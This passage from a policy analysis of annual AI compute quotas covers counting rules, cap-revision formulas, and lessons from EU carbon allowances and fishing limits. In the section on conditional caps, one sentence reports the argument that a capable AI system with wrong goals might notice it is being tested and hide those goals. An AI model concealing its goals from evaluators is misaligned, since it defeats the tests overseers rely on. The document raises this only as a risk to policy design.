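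There is a case for counting experiments against the quota whether or not compute for experiments limits progress. Exempting them would encourage developers to put more compute into research on better methods. That would seriously weaken the cap if compute for experiments does limit progress, as Whitfill and colleagues assume. If useful experiments need little compute, as Barnett's data suggest, counting them would use up few of developers' allowances.

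The existing exclusions also depend on people doing the research. The Commission leaves out compute that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans", and Aguirre leaves out trials discarded "on the basis of human judgment". When an AI system plans experiments, reads the results and changes the training method itself, neither exclusion clearly applies. To keep the exclusion, a developer could have an employee approve each decision. If all experiments counted, there would be no need to establish whether a person or an AI system had learned from them.

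Very small experiments may not be worth recording. A regulator could exempt those below 10^22 FLOP, or 1% of one allowance, but it would also need to limit each developer's yearly total of exempt compute. Otherwise a developer could run 100,000 such experiments and use almost 10^27 FLOP outside its quota.

### Synthetic data and distillation

Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate this synthetic data, including discarded samples, so if a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, all 100 count. Publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt because a developer may be unable to tell it from other public data. In a quota scheme, a licensee could exploit this exemption by publishing its synthetic data before training on it.

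Erben and colleagues would exclude all compute used to generate reusable synthetic data. They note that one well-known dataset, UltraFeedback, drew on 17 models, many of them from companies that do not disclose their compute use. They also object to treating companies that generate data themselves differently from those that buy it. These are good reasons to leave the compute out of a per-model total, but not out of an annual quota, because a licensee knows how much compute it used to generate data this year and can count it once, even if it uses the data in ten later models. A licensee could still keep data generation out of its quota by paying an outside company to do it, so the quota would have to cover computation that a licensee commissions as well as what it performs itself.

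In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Suppose developer A trains a parent model with 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP and then distils it into five smaller models with 2 × 10^25 FLOP each, for a total of 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP. Under Aguirre's rule, each small model has a training compute of 1.52 × 10^27 FLOP. Adding the five to the parent gives 9.1 × 10^27 FLOP, more than the cap for all five licensees together. His rule therefore cannot determine how many allowances a developer owes.

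Counting a parent model's compute towards models distilled from it works much better for thresholds and ceilings than for quotas. Without this rule, a developer could distil a very capable model with so little compute that the result needed no licence. The European Commission does not require developers to count a parent's compute towards the cumulative total. But Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports that the original model's compute does count when deciding whether a distilled version is a general-purpose model. A quota scheme could similarly count the parent's compute against the quota once, in the year of its training, and include it in a separate total for every model distilled from it.

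A licensee could still save allowances by distilling a competitor's model, or a foreign one, because only the smaller training run would count against its quota. Counting the parent model's full training would be excessive, since someone else did that training, but the outputs the licensee obtains from the parent should at least count.

### Safety research

If safety research counts against the quota, developers may do less of it, especially if every experiment leaves less compute for their next product. Exempting it would remove this pressure but give developers a reason to relabel other work as safety research.

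The new label would often be partly true. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings guide the training, makes a model both better behaved and more useful. This is why Erben and colleagues advise against excluding safety techniques from compute totals.

The Commission's exception for purely diagnostic work is easier to police. It covers evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, as long as the work does not improve the model's capabilities. A developer could still abuse the exception by training on the test results, so the compute used to produce any results it trained on would have to count against the quota.

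A wider exemption would need a limit. If each licensee could use compute equal to 5 per cent of its quota for approved safety projects without counting it, A would have an exemption worth 160 allowances. That is 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, enough to train a model above the threshold in California's frontier law. The regulator could forbid licensees to release models trained under the exemption or use them to train others, but it could not stop researchers from applying what they had learned.

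### Running finished models

Leaving inference out of the quota keeps AI services available to the public, but encourages developers to make models that perform better by running longer on each question. Counting all inference would discourage this, but every customer's request would then use up allowance that could have gone to training. Erben and colleagues count inference as training compute when it is part of the training process, but not after the model's release. Aguirre proposes a separate limit on the rate of inference, in FLOP/s.

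A quota could count the inference a company uses to develop new models, such as when AI systems write training code or design experiments, and exempt inference for outside customers. The same chips and models may do both, so a developer could disguise research as customer use. It could also train on customers' conversations later, getting synthetic data from exempt inference.

### One licensee's year under four rules

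In one year, licensee A uses 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP for a pre-training run, 0.8 × 10^27 for reinforcement learning, 0.5 × 10^27 for experiments and 0.4 × 10^27 for generating synthetic data. Its quota is 3,200 allowances. The synthetic data is private but reusable, only people learn from the experiments, and none of the reinforcement learning compute goes into training reward models.

| Rule | What A pays for | Total (FLOP) | Allowances left |
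|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Pre-training | 1.5 × 10^27 | 1,700 |
| Erben and colleagues | Pre-training and reinforcement learning | 2.3 × 10^27 | 900 |
| European Commission | The same plus synthetic data | 2.7 × 10^27 | 500 |
| Broad | Everything | 3.2 × 10^27 | 0 |

Under the broad rule, A has used its whole quota. Under the narrow rule, it could use its remaining 1,700 allowances for more pre-training. Its actual compute use would then reach 4.9 × 10^27 FLOP, well above the 4 × 10^27 it would have used with no quota.

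The regulator could compensate by giving A only 1,500 allowances under the narrow rule. A's pre-training would then stay at its present level, but its other compute use, now 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP and more than half of its total, could grow without limit.

### A minimum definition and its costs

A workable minimum definition would count every operation that a licensee performs or commissions during the year to train a model, generate data or scores for training, or develop new training methods. It would include failed runs and inference for internal AI research, and would count each operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. Services for outside customers and purely diagnostic tests would be exempt unless the developer used their outputs for training. The regulator would record inherited compute separately for each model.

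This definition makes checking easier in one respect, because an inspector can subtract a few exempt activities from a company's total chip use instead of identifying every training run. The inspector would still depend heavily on the company's records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing threshold rules have no independent technical way to verify reported training compute. The exemption for customer services would probably cause the most disputes, since it may cover a large share of a developer's chips.

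Developers would also have to reveal more about confidential research than under a rule limited to pre-training. Commercial projects would displace some useful safety work, and failed experiments would hurt small licensees most. One failed run of 10^26 FLOP would use a quarter of E's yearly quota but about 3 per cent of A's.

The definition would need regular revision as training methods change. Erben and colleagues warn that any fixed definition encourages developers to design methods that satisfy its wording but defeat its purpose. European experience suggests that revision can be slow. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that the Commission had not committed to updating its compute threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. Revision also changes how much training a quota allowance permits, so the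 regulator should announce new counting rules before it issues allowances for the year in which those rules apply.

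## Setting the cap and deciding how it changes

Once the regulator has defined covered compute, it has to choose a cap for the first year and a rule for setting the cap in later years. Within a few years the rule matters more than the first cap, because a fixed cap limits developers less as better methods let them do more with the same compute.

### How fast the cap must fall

Let g be the factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows in a year, and r the factor by which the regulator is willing to let effective compute grow. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by efficiency, so each year

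new cap = old cap × r/g

With g = 3, which is close to most published estimates, a fixed cap lets effective compute grow threefold a year, or 27-fold in three years. To hold growth to r = 2, the regulator has to cut the cap by a third every year. The example cap of 8,000 allowances would fall to about 5,330 after one year, 3,560 after two and 2,370 after three.

The results are very sensitive to g. If AI systems speed up research enough that g reaches 6, a fixed cap lets effective compute grow 216-fold in three years. Holding growth to r = 2 then requires cutting the cap by two thirds every year, which leaves only 296 allowances after three years. The five licensees would share the equivalent of about 24,000 H100s running all year, down from 640,000.

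A regulator can do harm by underestimating or overestimating g. If it cuts the cap by a third a year when g is really 6, effective compute grows fourfold a year and reaches 64 times its starting level after three years, instead of the intended eight times. If it cuts the cap by two thirds a year when g is really 3, effective compute does not grow. The cap may also lower g. If scarce compute slows research, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, a regulator using last year's value of g will cut the cap too deeply.

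Choosing r means judging how quickly people can study new capabilities and prepare for them. If Whitfill and colleagues' slope holds, r = 2 would let the length of tasks that models can complete grow by about 37 per cent a year. Between 2019 and 2025, that length more than tripled each year.

### Four paths for the cap

The regulator could fix the cap, raise it on a schedule, index it to algorithmic efficiency, or raise it only when developers meet stated safety conditions. The table shows each path over three years, starting from 8,000 allowances. The scheduled rise is 40 per cent a year, which is how fast compute per dollar improves, according to *Slowdown After 2028*, an online analysis of AI hardware trends.

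| Path | Allowances after three years | Growth in effective compute if g = 3 | Growth if g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 8,000 | 27-fold | 216-fold |
| Scheduled rise of 40% a year | 22,000 | 74-fold | 593-fold |
| Indexed to efficiency, with r = 2 | 2,370 if g = 3; 296 if g = 6 | 8-fold | 8-fold |
| Conditional, with the conditions not yet met | 8,000 | 27-fold | 216-fold |

A fixed cap is the simplest to write into law and needs no estimate of g. But the regulator has no control over how much the cap slows development, since that depends on how fast methods improve.

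A scheduled rise in the cap suits developers best, because they can spend the same amount every year and use all the hardware it buys. It makes sense if the aim is to prevent sudden surges in compute, but it works against limiting capability, because it adds hardware growth to efficiency growth that is already fast.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has suggested a relative limit that would have a similar effect. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he gives the example of requiring companies to use 80 per cent of their compute to serve customers and at most 20 per cent for research and development. The regulator would not have to choose a number of operations. But a company that doubled its stock of chips could also double its research compute, so total research compute would have no upper limit.

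Indexing is the only one of the four paths that controls effective compute directly, and it requires measuring g every year. The regulator could set a fixed score on a private test and record the least compute any licensee needed to reach it. Licensees would then have a reason to keep their most efficient methods out of the measured runs, because a lower measured g means a smaller cut. An industry-wide index would also affect licensees unequally. With a cut of one third, a company whose methods became four times as efficient in a year would have 2.7 times as much effective compute as before, while one whose methods became 1.5 times as efficient would have no more than before.

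The table shows that until developers meet the conditions, effective compute grows exactly as it would under a fixed cap. The conditional path is therefore not a pause, though it sounds like the most cautious option. To turn it into a pause, the regulator would have to combine it with indexing, so that the cap fell by a factor of g each year and rose above that path only when developers met the conditions.

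It is also hard to write conditions that a regulator can check. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions in their draft treaty, including a strong field of alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) with a record of solving problems over several years. They also want an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligent AI work, and strong controls on misuse and proliferation. An official can check how long a research record is, but whether a consensus exists is a matter of opinion, and the people with the most relevant expertise often work for the companies that want more compute.

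A rule that raised the cap on the basis of test results would be easier to write, but the tests might miss some of the worst faults. Kokotajlo argues that a capable AI system with the wrong goals might recognise that it was being tested and hide those goals until hiding them no longer mattered.

### Numerical limits that people have proposed

Aguirre proposes limits of 10^27 FLOP for training a model and 10^20 FLOP/s for running one, to stop AI systems from becoming too powerful and from working too quickly. The training limit equals 1,000 allowances in the example scheme, and the running limit is the combined top speed of about 100,000 H100s. He would allow more powerful systems only after people had developed the scientific understanding and the institutions to build them safely, and he wants humanity as a whole to make the decision to allow them deliberately.

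Scher and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set their limits much lower because they want to stop progress towards superintelligence while letting people keep using today's AI. They would ban training runs starting at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, and require approval for runs starting at 10^22.

The draft also forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. At 40 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but they could reach the lower threshold in less than three weeks. The limit therefore protects the ban much better than it protects the approval rule.

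These limits can stay fixed because the treaty would also restrict research on better algorithms. Inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, and governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The research restrictions are meant to bring g in the formula close to 1. A quota scheme that doesn't restrict research has to change the cap to account for g.

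Plan A, the plan in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, describes its main limit in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) as a moving ceiling on AI capability, which the United States and China raise together at the same rate. They stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AI systems are about as capable as the most brilliant people, and use those systems to work on alignment.

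Plan A lets compute grow quickly in the meantime. The world's stock of compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude (fivefold) a year from 2030 to 2033, and by 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year from 2034 to 2040, according to a supplement quoted in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. The American cap for 2032 is 5 billion H100-equivalent chips. The plan also limits inference according to how much privacy users have. At most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide could serve consumers with a guarantee that nobody keeps their data. The limit is 100 million where that guarantee is only probabilistic, and 100 billion where there is none.

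None of these numbers is a total that a regulator could divide among licensees. Aguirre's figures apply to each model, Scher and colleagues' apply to each training run, and Plan A's cover the hardware of a country or the world. Under the example cap, the five licensees could do eight runs a year at Aguirre's training limit, or 8,000 at Scher and colleagues' limit. A quota scheme could use Aguirre's 10^27 FLOP as its per-run ceiling, but it would still need a separate figure for the cap.

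Any figure set in law will soon look out of date. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that the number of notable models above 10^26 FLOP will rise from 10 by 2026 to more than 200 by 2030. A per-run ceiling at that level would therefore constrain many more companies every year, and they would press the government to raise it. Meanwhile, better methods would make models below the ceiling more dangerous, which is a reason to lower it.

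### Who would decide a revision

In a national scheme, the legislature could require a review every year or two and leave the decision to the regulator. The most important detail is which cap applies if the review produces no decision. If the old cap stays in force, delay favours developers who want a looser limit, because effective compute keeps growing. The law could instead make the indexed cut automatic unless the regulator publishes reasons for a different figure. The European Commission has been slow to update its own threshold, which suggests that relying on the regulator's discretion alone is not enough.

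Elected politicians could set r, which determines how fast AI capability may grow, and a technical body could measure g and use the formula to calculate the cap. These roles would be harder to separate in practice. If the body chose g = 4 rather than g = 3, the next year's cap would be a quarter lower, so licensees would fight over which tests it used.

An international cap needs agreement between governments. Scher and colleagues propose an Executive Council that begins with the United States and China and can admit other powerful states, while a technical body coordinates restrictions and verification. They keep the council small because an agreement is easier to change when fewer parties have to consent. But with only two members, either one can block a change. A vote among more countries would remove that veto, but neither the United States nor China is likely to accept a limit on its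 own companies that it voted against.

Plan A leaves the matter to bargaining between nations, which generally ban practices that most of them, weighted by bargaining power, consider unsafe. In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI systems that keep learning while in use. Chinese regulators think the research is acceptable, but American regulators want a ban. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

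*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, argues that this agreement is incomplete. The plan explains in detail how each country could watch the other's data centres and, as a last resort, destroy them, but it gives no procedure for settling disputes before that point. Agreements normally narrow what the parties can bargain over, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system is supposed to do. The critic doubts the omission is accidental, because a procedure that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing. There is little reason to think that the strongest party in a negotiation will make the wisest decision about safety.

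One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and thought it had chosen well. He invited the critic to propose something better than power politics, and said the team might work on a procedure later. Even without one, he argued, open research and mutual deterrence would significantly improve on the present situation. The critic answered that the lack of structure would discourage governments from signing, because signing would put their economies at a rival's mercy.

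The reply is reasonable for questions nobody can foresee, such as what to do about a new kind of learning. Kokotajlo also compares his proposed arrangement to the contact between American and Soviet staff in the Second World War, with hundreds of officials on each side talking every day. But a quota scheme has to issue a definite number of allowances before each year begins, so both governments need to agree in advance on a default figure in case they are still arguing on 31 December.

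The first cap might well be national. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that he partly regretted writing a scenario in which nothing important happens before a deal with China. He now thinks domestic regulation would be easier to pass and would make a deal more likely. A country that acts first could start with its own review procedure and offer it as a model, but it would have to decide how far to tighten its cap before others joined.

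### Predictability for investors and room to tighten

Developers commit money long before they use the compute. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* explains that AI companies once had to rent only small amounts of compute, but now need new data centres and more chip factories, which take several years to build. A company that orders a data centre this year would like to know the cap for the year it opens and for several years after.

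An indexed cap cannot give it that certainty. In the example, the cap three years ahead could be 2,370 allowances or 296, depending on g. If the regulator promised a figure in advance, it would be bound by that figure even if methods improved twice as fast as expected, when it would most want to tighten the cap.

Investors in a data centre are partly protected if the cap falls, because the owner can use the same chips to serve customers, as long as inference for outside users remains exempt. The owner may earn less than it hoped, but it doesn't lose the whole investment. The regulator could reduce the uncertainty further by fixing the cap for two years and publishing a range for the three years after that, calculated from a low and a high estimate of g. It would also need the power to set the cap below this range in an emergency, and it would have to publish the evidence for doing so.

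A cap that starts too low is easier to correct than one that starts too high. The regulator can raise a low cap by issuing more allowances within weeks, and developers with spare chips can use them immediately. Under a high cap, developers will build hardware and hire staff to match, and will resist a cut. Forethought, a research organisation, similarly argues that governments can allow more hardware later but will be very reluctant to destroy valuable existing data centres. This favours starting low and loosening the cap later, provided that the delay does not drive development abroad or lose the scheme its political support.

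Political support is also the main reason Alexander gives for not going too slowly. Arms-control agreements seldom last. The START treaties between the United States and Russia held for a few decades before being suspended in 2023 and expiring in 2026, while the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. He also expects each country to hide some chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could find 98.5 per cent of them, and that a secret project using the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Better chips and algorithms will also make dangerous training runs easier to hide. He concludes that a slowdown should achieve its purpose within a decade or two. Kokotajlo points out that Plan A still allows the pause to continue indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment.

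### The jump when a cap ends

A training quota limits how much compute licensees use for training, but they can keep buying chips to serve customers. If the cap ends, they can move those chips into training almost at once. The longer the cap has lasted and the lower it has fallen, the more training compute can jump.

Suppose the five licensees keep their spending constant, so that the training compute they can afford grows only 1.4-fold a year as hardware gets cheaper. They started at 10,000 allowances' worth, and after five years they could afford about 53,800. If the cap has stayed at 8,000, lifting it lets training compute rise 6.7-fold. If the regulator has followed the indexed path with g = 3 and r = 2, the cap is down to about 1,050 and the possible jump is 51-fold. If the regulator has lowered the cap fast enough to hold effective compute steady, only 33 allowances remain and the possible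 jump is about 1,600-fold. The more tightly the cap has limited capability, the more training compute can jump when the cap is lifted.

If task length grows with compute at the rate Whitfill and colleagues estimate, a 51-fold increase in compute would make the tasks that models can complete about six times as long. Without the cap, that growth would have taken several years. Once the cap is lifted, it could happen in the time it takes to train one new generation of models. Developers would also be able to try methods that had needed too much compute to test at scale.

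Forethought examines the reverse case in Plan A, which holds back software from about 2030 while compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, about five times as fast. If the deal broke down in 2033, the explosion would be 25 times as fast as it would have been without the deal. If it broke down in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times as fast, so a year-long process could finish in a day. Companies would also have a stock of published but forbidden algorithms ready to use.

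Kokotajlo accepts that compute would build up, and Plan A tries to make the build-up reversible. The United States and China would each place their data centres where the other could destroy them, and if either broke the agreement, each would destroy the other's. Forethought doubts that a government would go through with this, since it would lose its own data centres too, and both countries would lose much of their industry. A national quota has no equivalent threat, and it is hard to imagine a legislature repealing a cap and ordering the destruction of data centres at the same time.

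A gradual exit would help if the scheme ends by choice. The law could bar the regulator from more than doubling the cap in any year, so a 51-fold gap would take almost six years to close. With g = 3, effective compute would still grow sixfold a year during that time. But the rule would disappear with the cap if a new government repealed the law or a treaty collapsed.

Only a limit on the hardware itself would survive that. Forethought leans towards starting with a ban on new compute and chip factories, and letting capability rise slowly through better software. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement prefers a similar plan and guesses that heavy restrictions on compute supply could by themselves gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Another points out that an algorithmic breakthrough matters much more when chips are plentiful than when they are scarce.

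Forethought concedes two serious drawbacks. Developers short of compute may turn from large models whose written reasoning people can read to smaller models that reason in a form people cannot follow. Better software is also easier to steal than a data centre, so a secret project could benefit from every advance the licensed companies made.

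## Why caps are set too high and how to prevent it

A rule that lowers the cap every year does little good at first if the starting cap is higher than what developers would have used anyway. Suppose five licensees would use 10^28 FLOP in total but tell the regulator they need 30 per cent more. The regulator believes them and issues 13,000 allowances, enough for 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP. Every licensee then has more allowances than it can use, so nobody needs to buy any and an allowance is worth almost nothing. The companies file their reports and surrender their allowances, but they train exactly as they would have without the cap.

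Cutting the inflated claims by a fifth still leaves 10,400 allowances, 400 more than the licensees would use. To cut actual use by a fifth, the regulator would have to cut the claims by 38 per cent, and it could work out that figure only if it knew how inflated they were. Governments have had this problem for decades when limiting carbon dioxide emissions and fish catches.

### Europe's first carbon allowances

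The European Union's Emissions Trading System requires power stations and large factories to surrender one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. In its first period, from 2005 to 2007, each government decided in a national plan how many allowances its own plants would get.

Nobody had reliable records of those installations' past emissions. *Over-Allocation or Abatement?* (Ellerman and Buchner, 2006) reports that governments relied largely on figures that companies volunteered, and had too little time to verify them properly. Companies knew that their allocations would depend on these figures, so they had a reason to choose higher estimates when they were unsure. Officials did check the submissions against other records, however, and companies had some reason to object if a competitor exaggerated. The European Commission also cut 290 million allowances from the plans, or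 nearly 100 million a year.

Traders did not know total emissions until spring 2006. On 25 April the Netherlands and the Czech Republic announced that their installations had emitted 7 and 15 per cent less than their allocations. Other countries followed, and the price of an allowance fell from €29.20 on Monday 24 April to €13.35 that Friday. It reached €11.50 on 2 May, as IEMA's *Commission reassures on carbon price crash* (2006) reports. By October, Ellerman and Buchner had data for 23 countries.

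| Country | Allowances for 2005 (millions) | Emissions in 2005 (million tonnes) | Surplus or shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 495.0 | 474.0 | +4.2% |
| Poland | 235.6 | 205.4 | +12.8% |
| France | 150.4 | 131.3 | +12.7% |
| Lithuania | 13.5 | 6.6 | +51.1% |
| Italy | 215.8 | 225.3 | −4.4% |
| United Kingdom | 206.0 | 242.5 | −17.7% |
| All 23 countries | 2,087.9 | 2,006.6 | +3.9% |

Governments were also holding back allowances for auctions and new plants. Including a year's share of these roughly doubles the surplus, to 8 per cent.

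A surplus does not prove over-allocation. Some companies had cut their emissions in order to sell allowances, and others had simply produced less than they expected. To separate these cases from over-allocation, Ellerman and Buchner compare a country's net surplus with the total surplus of those installations that had allowances to spare:

net ratio = net surplus / total surplus of installations with a surplus

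The ratio is low when some installations are short of allowances and others have a surplus, as happens in a normally working market. It approaches 1 when nearly all have a surplus, and Lithuania's was 1. Countries with ratios above 0.6 held about 29 per cent of all allowances, and Ellerman and Buchner estimate that over-allocation in those countries may have reached 100 million allowances, or about 5 per cent of the European total.

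It is unclear how far companies had inflated their baselines. Emissions in 2005 were 3.4 per cent below the baseline figures, although electricity output had grown by about 5.5 per cent since 2002 and industrial output by about 4 per cent. Companies may have become cleaner or the baselines may have been too high, and it is very hard to tell which once a scheme has started.

The surplus continued in 2006. Ellerman and Buchner (2008), in *Over-allocation or abatement?*, found that emissions were about 3 per cent below allocations across 2005 and 2006. Companies could not carry first-period allowances into the next period, so the price had fallen to a few cents by the end of 2007.

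### A second surplus after 2008

When the Commission reviewed the national plans for 2008 to 2012, it had verified emissions data for 2005, and it cut the caps in most of them. Allowances traded near €30 in the middle of 2008. Then the recession closed factories and reduced demand for electricity. Emissions under the scheme fell from about 2.1 billion tonnes in 2008 to about 1.9 billion in 2009, and stayed close to that level in 2010 and 2011. The cap did not fall, because governments had fixed it before the recession.

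Offset credits made the surplus larger. Instead of allowances, companies could surrender credits from projects that reduced emissions in other countries, and they used more than a billion of them between 2008 and 2012. The combined yearly supply of allowances and credits rose from about 2.1 billion in 2008 to about 2.3 billion in 2011, while emissions were falling. By the start of 2013 there were roughly two billion spare allowances, enough to cover a whole year's emissions, and the price had dropped to about €7.

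Europe eventually tightened its cap and created a reserve that withdraws surplus allowances. Christoph, who acknowledges both the over-allocation and the questionable offsets, points out that emissions under the scheme have since fallen by about 47 per cent. This is good evidence that a scheme can recover from a bad start. But a compute regulator would have to recover faster, because each FLOP yields more capability every year, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide did the same damage in 2013 as in 2005.

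### Catch limits above scientific advice

Fisheries ministers have much better information than the governments that wrote the first carbon plans. Each year the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental scientific body, advises on how much of each fish stock fleets can safely catch. The European Commission proposes limits, and member states' ministers settle most of them in a few days of private negotiation each December.

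Each country has a fixed share of every stock, based on its historical catches. So a minister who wants more fish for the national fleet has to raise the total for everyone or arrange a swap with another country. John Gummer, a former British fisheries minister, said that arguments about the limits are about conservation only when they concern somebody else's country.

*Landing the blame* (Carpenter, Kleinjans and colleagues, 2016) compared EU catch limits with scientific advice for 2001 to 2015, using about 1,500 decisions for which both figures existed. It weighted the results by tonnage and counted limits below the advice as zero excess, so cautious decisions could not offset generous ones. On average, ministers exceeded the advice by 20 per cent, or about 470,000 tonnes a year. The excess fell from 33 per cent in 2001 to 7 per cent in 2015, but ministers were exceeding the advice as often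 as before, in about seven in ten decisions.

Spain and Portugal received the largest quotas relative to the advice, 37 per cent above it, and Finland the smallest, 10 per cent above. In general, the countries facing the deepest recommended cuts exceeded the advice by the most. This can become a cycle, because an overfished stock needs a deeper cut the next year, which is even harder for a minister to accept.

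Campaigners have measured the trend since then. FishSec's *Recommendations on fishing opportunities* (2025) cites a peak of 71 per cent of analysed limits exceeding the advice in 2016. ClientEarth's *Taking stock 2024* (2024) puts the share at 48 per cent in 2020 and 24 per cent in 2024. Ministers follow the advice most closely where the data are good. In 2024 they exceeded it for 20 per cent of stocks with a full scientific assessment and 44 per cent of stocks with only precautionary advice, which scientists give when data are limited. They also exceeded it for 46 per cent of stocks that boats catch mainly by accident, compared with 9 per cent of stocks that boats target.

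The advice itself can be too high. GEOMAR's *Why Europe's Fisheries Management Needs a Rethink* (2025) describes an "overfishing ratchet" in the western Baltic. ICES forecast recoveries of cod and herring that never happened, the Commission often proposed more than ICES advised, and ministers approved the proposals or went even higher. Some limits were so high that boats stopped fishing before they reached them, because the last fish cost more to catch than they were worth. Those caps had no effect, just as a cap of 13,000 allowances would have no effect on the five licensees.

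Zimmermann, Kraus and Kempf (2025), in *Has European fisheries management systematically failed?*, reply that the forecasts were too optimistic, but not deliberately. Warming and loss of oxygen changed the Baltic faster than models built on past observations could predict. ICES has corrected for such errors since 2020, and in 2025 its forecasts for 63 stocks differed from later observations by an average of 3 per cent. Both sides accept that the Baltic forecasts were too high, but they disagree about why and about whether the problem is general. Wider data support a less pessimistic view than GEOMAR's. The European Commission's *Sustainable fishing in the EU* (2026) reports that fleets overfished 67.5 per cent of assessed stocks in the north-east Atlantic in 2003 but 31 per cent in 2024.

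Limits are weakest where no single body sets the total. The countries that fish for north-east Atlantic mackerel have failed for years to agree on shares and have set their own quotas. As a result, catches exceeded scientific advice by an average of 39 per cent over 15 years, according to the Marine Stewardship Council's *Mackerel supplies under threat as new scientific advice recommends 77% cut*. Scientists recommended that 77 per cent cut for 2026.

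In the United States, federal law has since 2006 required regional councils, whose members include fishing industry representatives, to keep annual catch limits at or below the level their scientific committees recommend. The rule covered nearly all federally managed stocks by 2011. In recent government counts, fleets were overfishing fewer than one in ten of the stocks whose status scientists know. The comparison with Europe is inexact because the United States manages most of these stocks without negotiating with its neighbours, and it was already reducing overfishing before the new limits applied. But council members face much the same pressure from fishing companies as European ministers do, and the law gives them far less room to yield to it.

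### The same pressures on a compute cap

Developers know much more about their future compute use than any regulator could. A company's plans for next year's training runs exist mainly in its internal documents, and it can change them at any time. Chip orders and electricity contracts provide a partial check, but a developer could claim that chips it bought to serve customers were meant for training. Owners may misreport even equipment that inspectors can measure. In a 2019 study of fishing boats described by the European Commission, most of the engines that inspectors tested were more powerful than certified.

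Exaggerating benefits a company even if no other company does it. If licensee A claims 5,200 allowances instead of 4,000 while the others tell the truth, total claims rise to 11,200. If every claim is then cut by one fifth, A receives 4,160, which is more than it needs, and only its honest competitors have to reduce their training. With only five licensees, the others might well notice, and they would either exaggerate too or report A. They would have less reason to complain if all five exaggerated by a similar amount.

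Forecasting errors could also be far larger for compute than they were for carbon. Europe's first-year surplus was only 4 per cent, or 8 per cent with the reserves, but it still halved the price in a week. If next year's compute cap were set one fifth below Kumar and Manning's forecast of 4.1-fold growth, it would allow about 3.3 times this year's use, and would restrict nobody if use only tripled. A fall in AI investment or a shortage of chips could push use below the cap, as Europe's recession did with emissions.

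Fast growth also shortens the effect of some mistakes. If the regulator issued 13,000 allowances and held the cap there, demand growing fourfold a year would absorb the excess well before the end of the next year. The more lasting danger is a cap that the regulator recalculates every year from developers' own forecasts. If the regulator bases the cap on measured efficiency instead, licensees gain by understating their progress.

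A loose cap would mainly benefit a handful of companies and spread its risks across everyone else. Fishing has the same imbalance, but fishing companies that accept a lower limit now can expect larger catches when the stock recovers. Unused compute does not grow back, so a licensee has less commercial reason to want a strict limit. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly supported slowing down, which may help. But a company can sincerely want the whole industry to slow down while arguing that its own quota is too small.

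Governments would have similar motives if several countries took part. In Europe's first carbon trading period, Polish installations had 30 million allowances to spare while British ones were 36 million short, so industries with generous governments could sell allowances to those with stricter ones. The American and Chinese governments would each be tempted to accept their own developers' claims and question those of the other country's developers. If an agreement fixed each country's percentage share but left the total for later, either government could get more compute for its companies only by raising the total, which is the same problem the ministers face in December.

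Exemptions for safety research and Christoph's safety multiplier are close equivalents of offset credits, and both can let licensees use more compute than the official cap.

### Verified use before the first cap

The simplest protection against inflated baselines is to measure compute use for at least a year before issuing any allowances. During that time, auditors could compare developers' reports with cloud records, chip purchases and electricity bills, and the regulator could find mistakes in its counting rules. If European governments had measured carbon emissions this way before issuing allowances, they would have seen most of the problem in 2004 instead of 2006.

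A developer that expects its measured use to affect its future quota has a reason to train more during the base year. The regulator could avoid this by choosing a year that ended before anyone proposed the scheme, but figures from that year go out of date quickly. If compute use grows 4.1-fold a year, use two years ago was about a seventeenth of what it is today.

Verified data also can't show what developers would have done next. Suppose auditors confirm that the licensees used 10^28 FLOP last year, and the regulator sets this year's cap at 80 per cent of that. If their use would otherwise have grown 4.1-fold, the real reduction is about 80 per cent, not 20. The licensees will say, correctly, that the cap is much stricter than it looks, and will ask the regulator to start from a forecast instead. Europe's second surplus began in much the same way, when governments had verified emissions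 data but still had to guess at the next five years.

It would be better to set the cap using the rule in the previous section, which multiplies the old cap by r/g, than to define it as a percentage below expected demand. The rule needs no forecast of what developers want. Developers can still argue about how fast AI capability should grow and how fast methods are improving, but their spending plans no longer affect the cap. Verified use then matters mainly for setting the first cap and for checking whether later caps have any effect.

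### Advice that ministers can ignore

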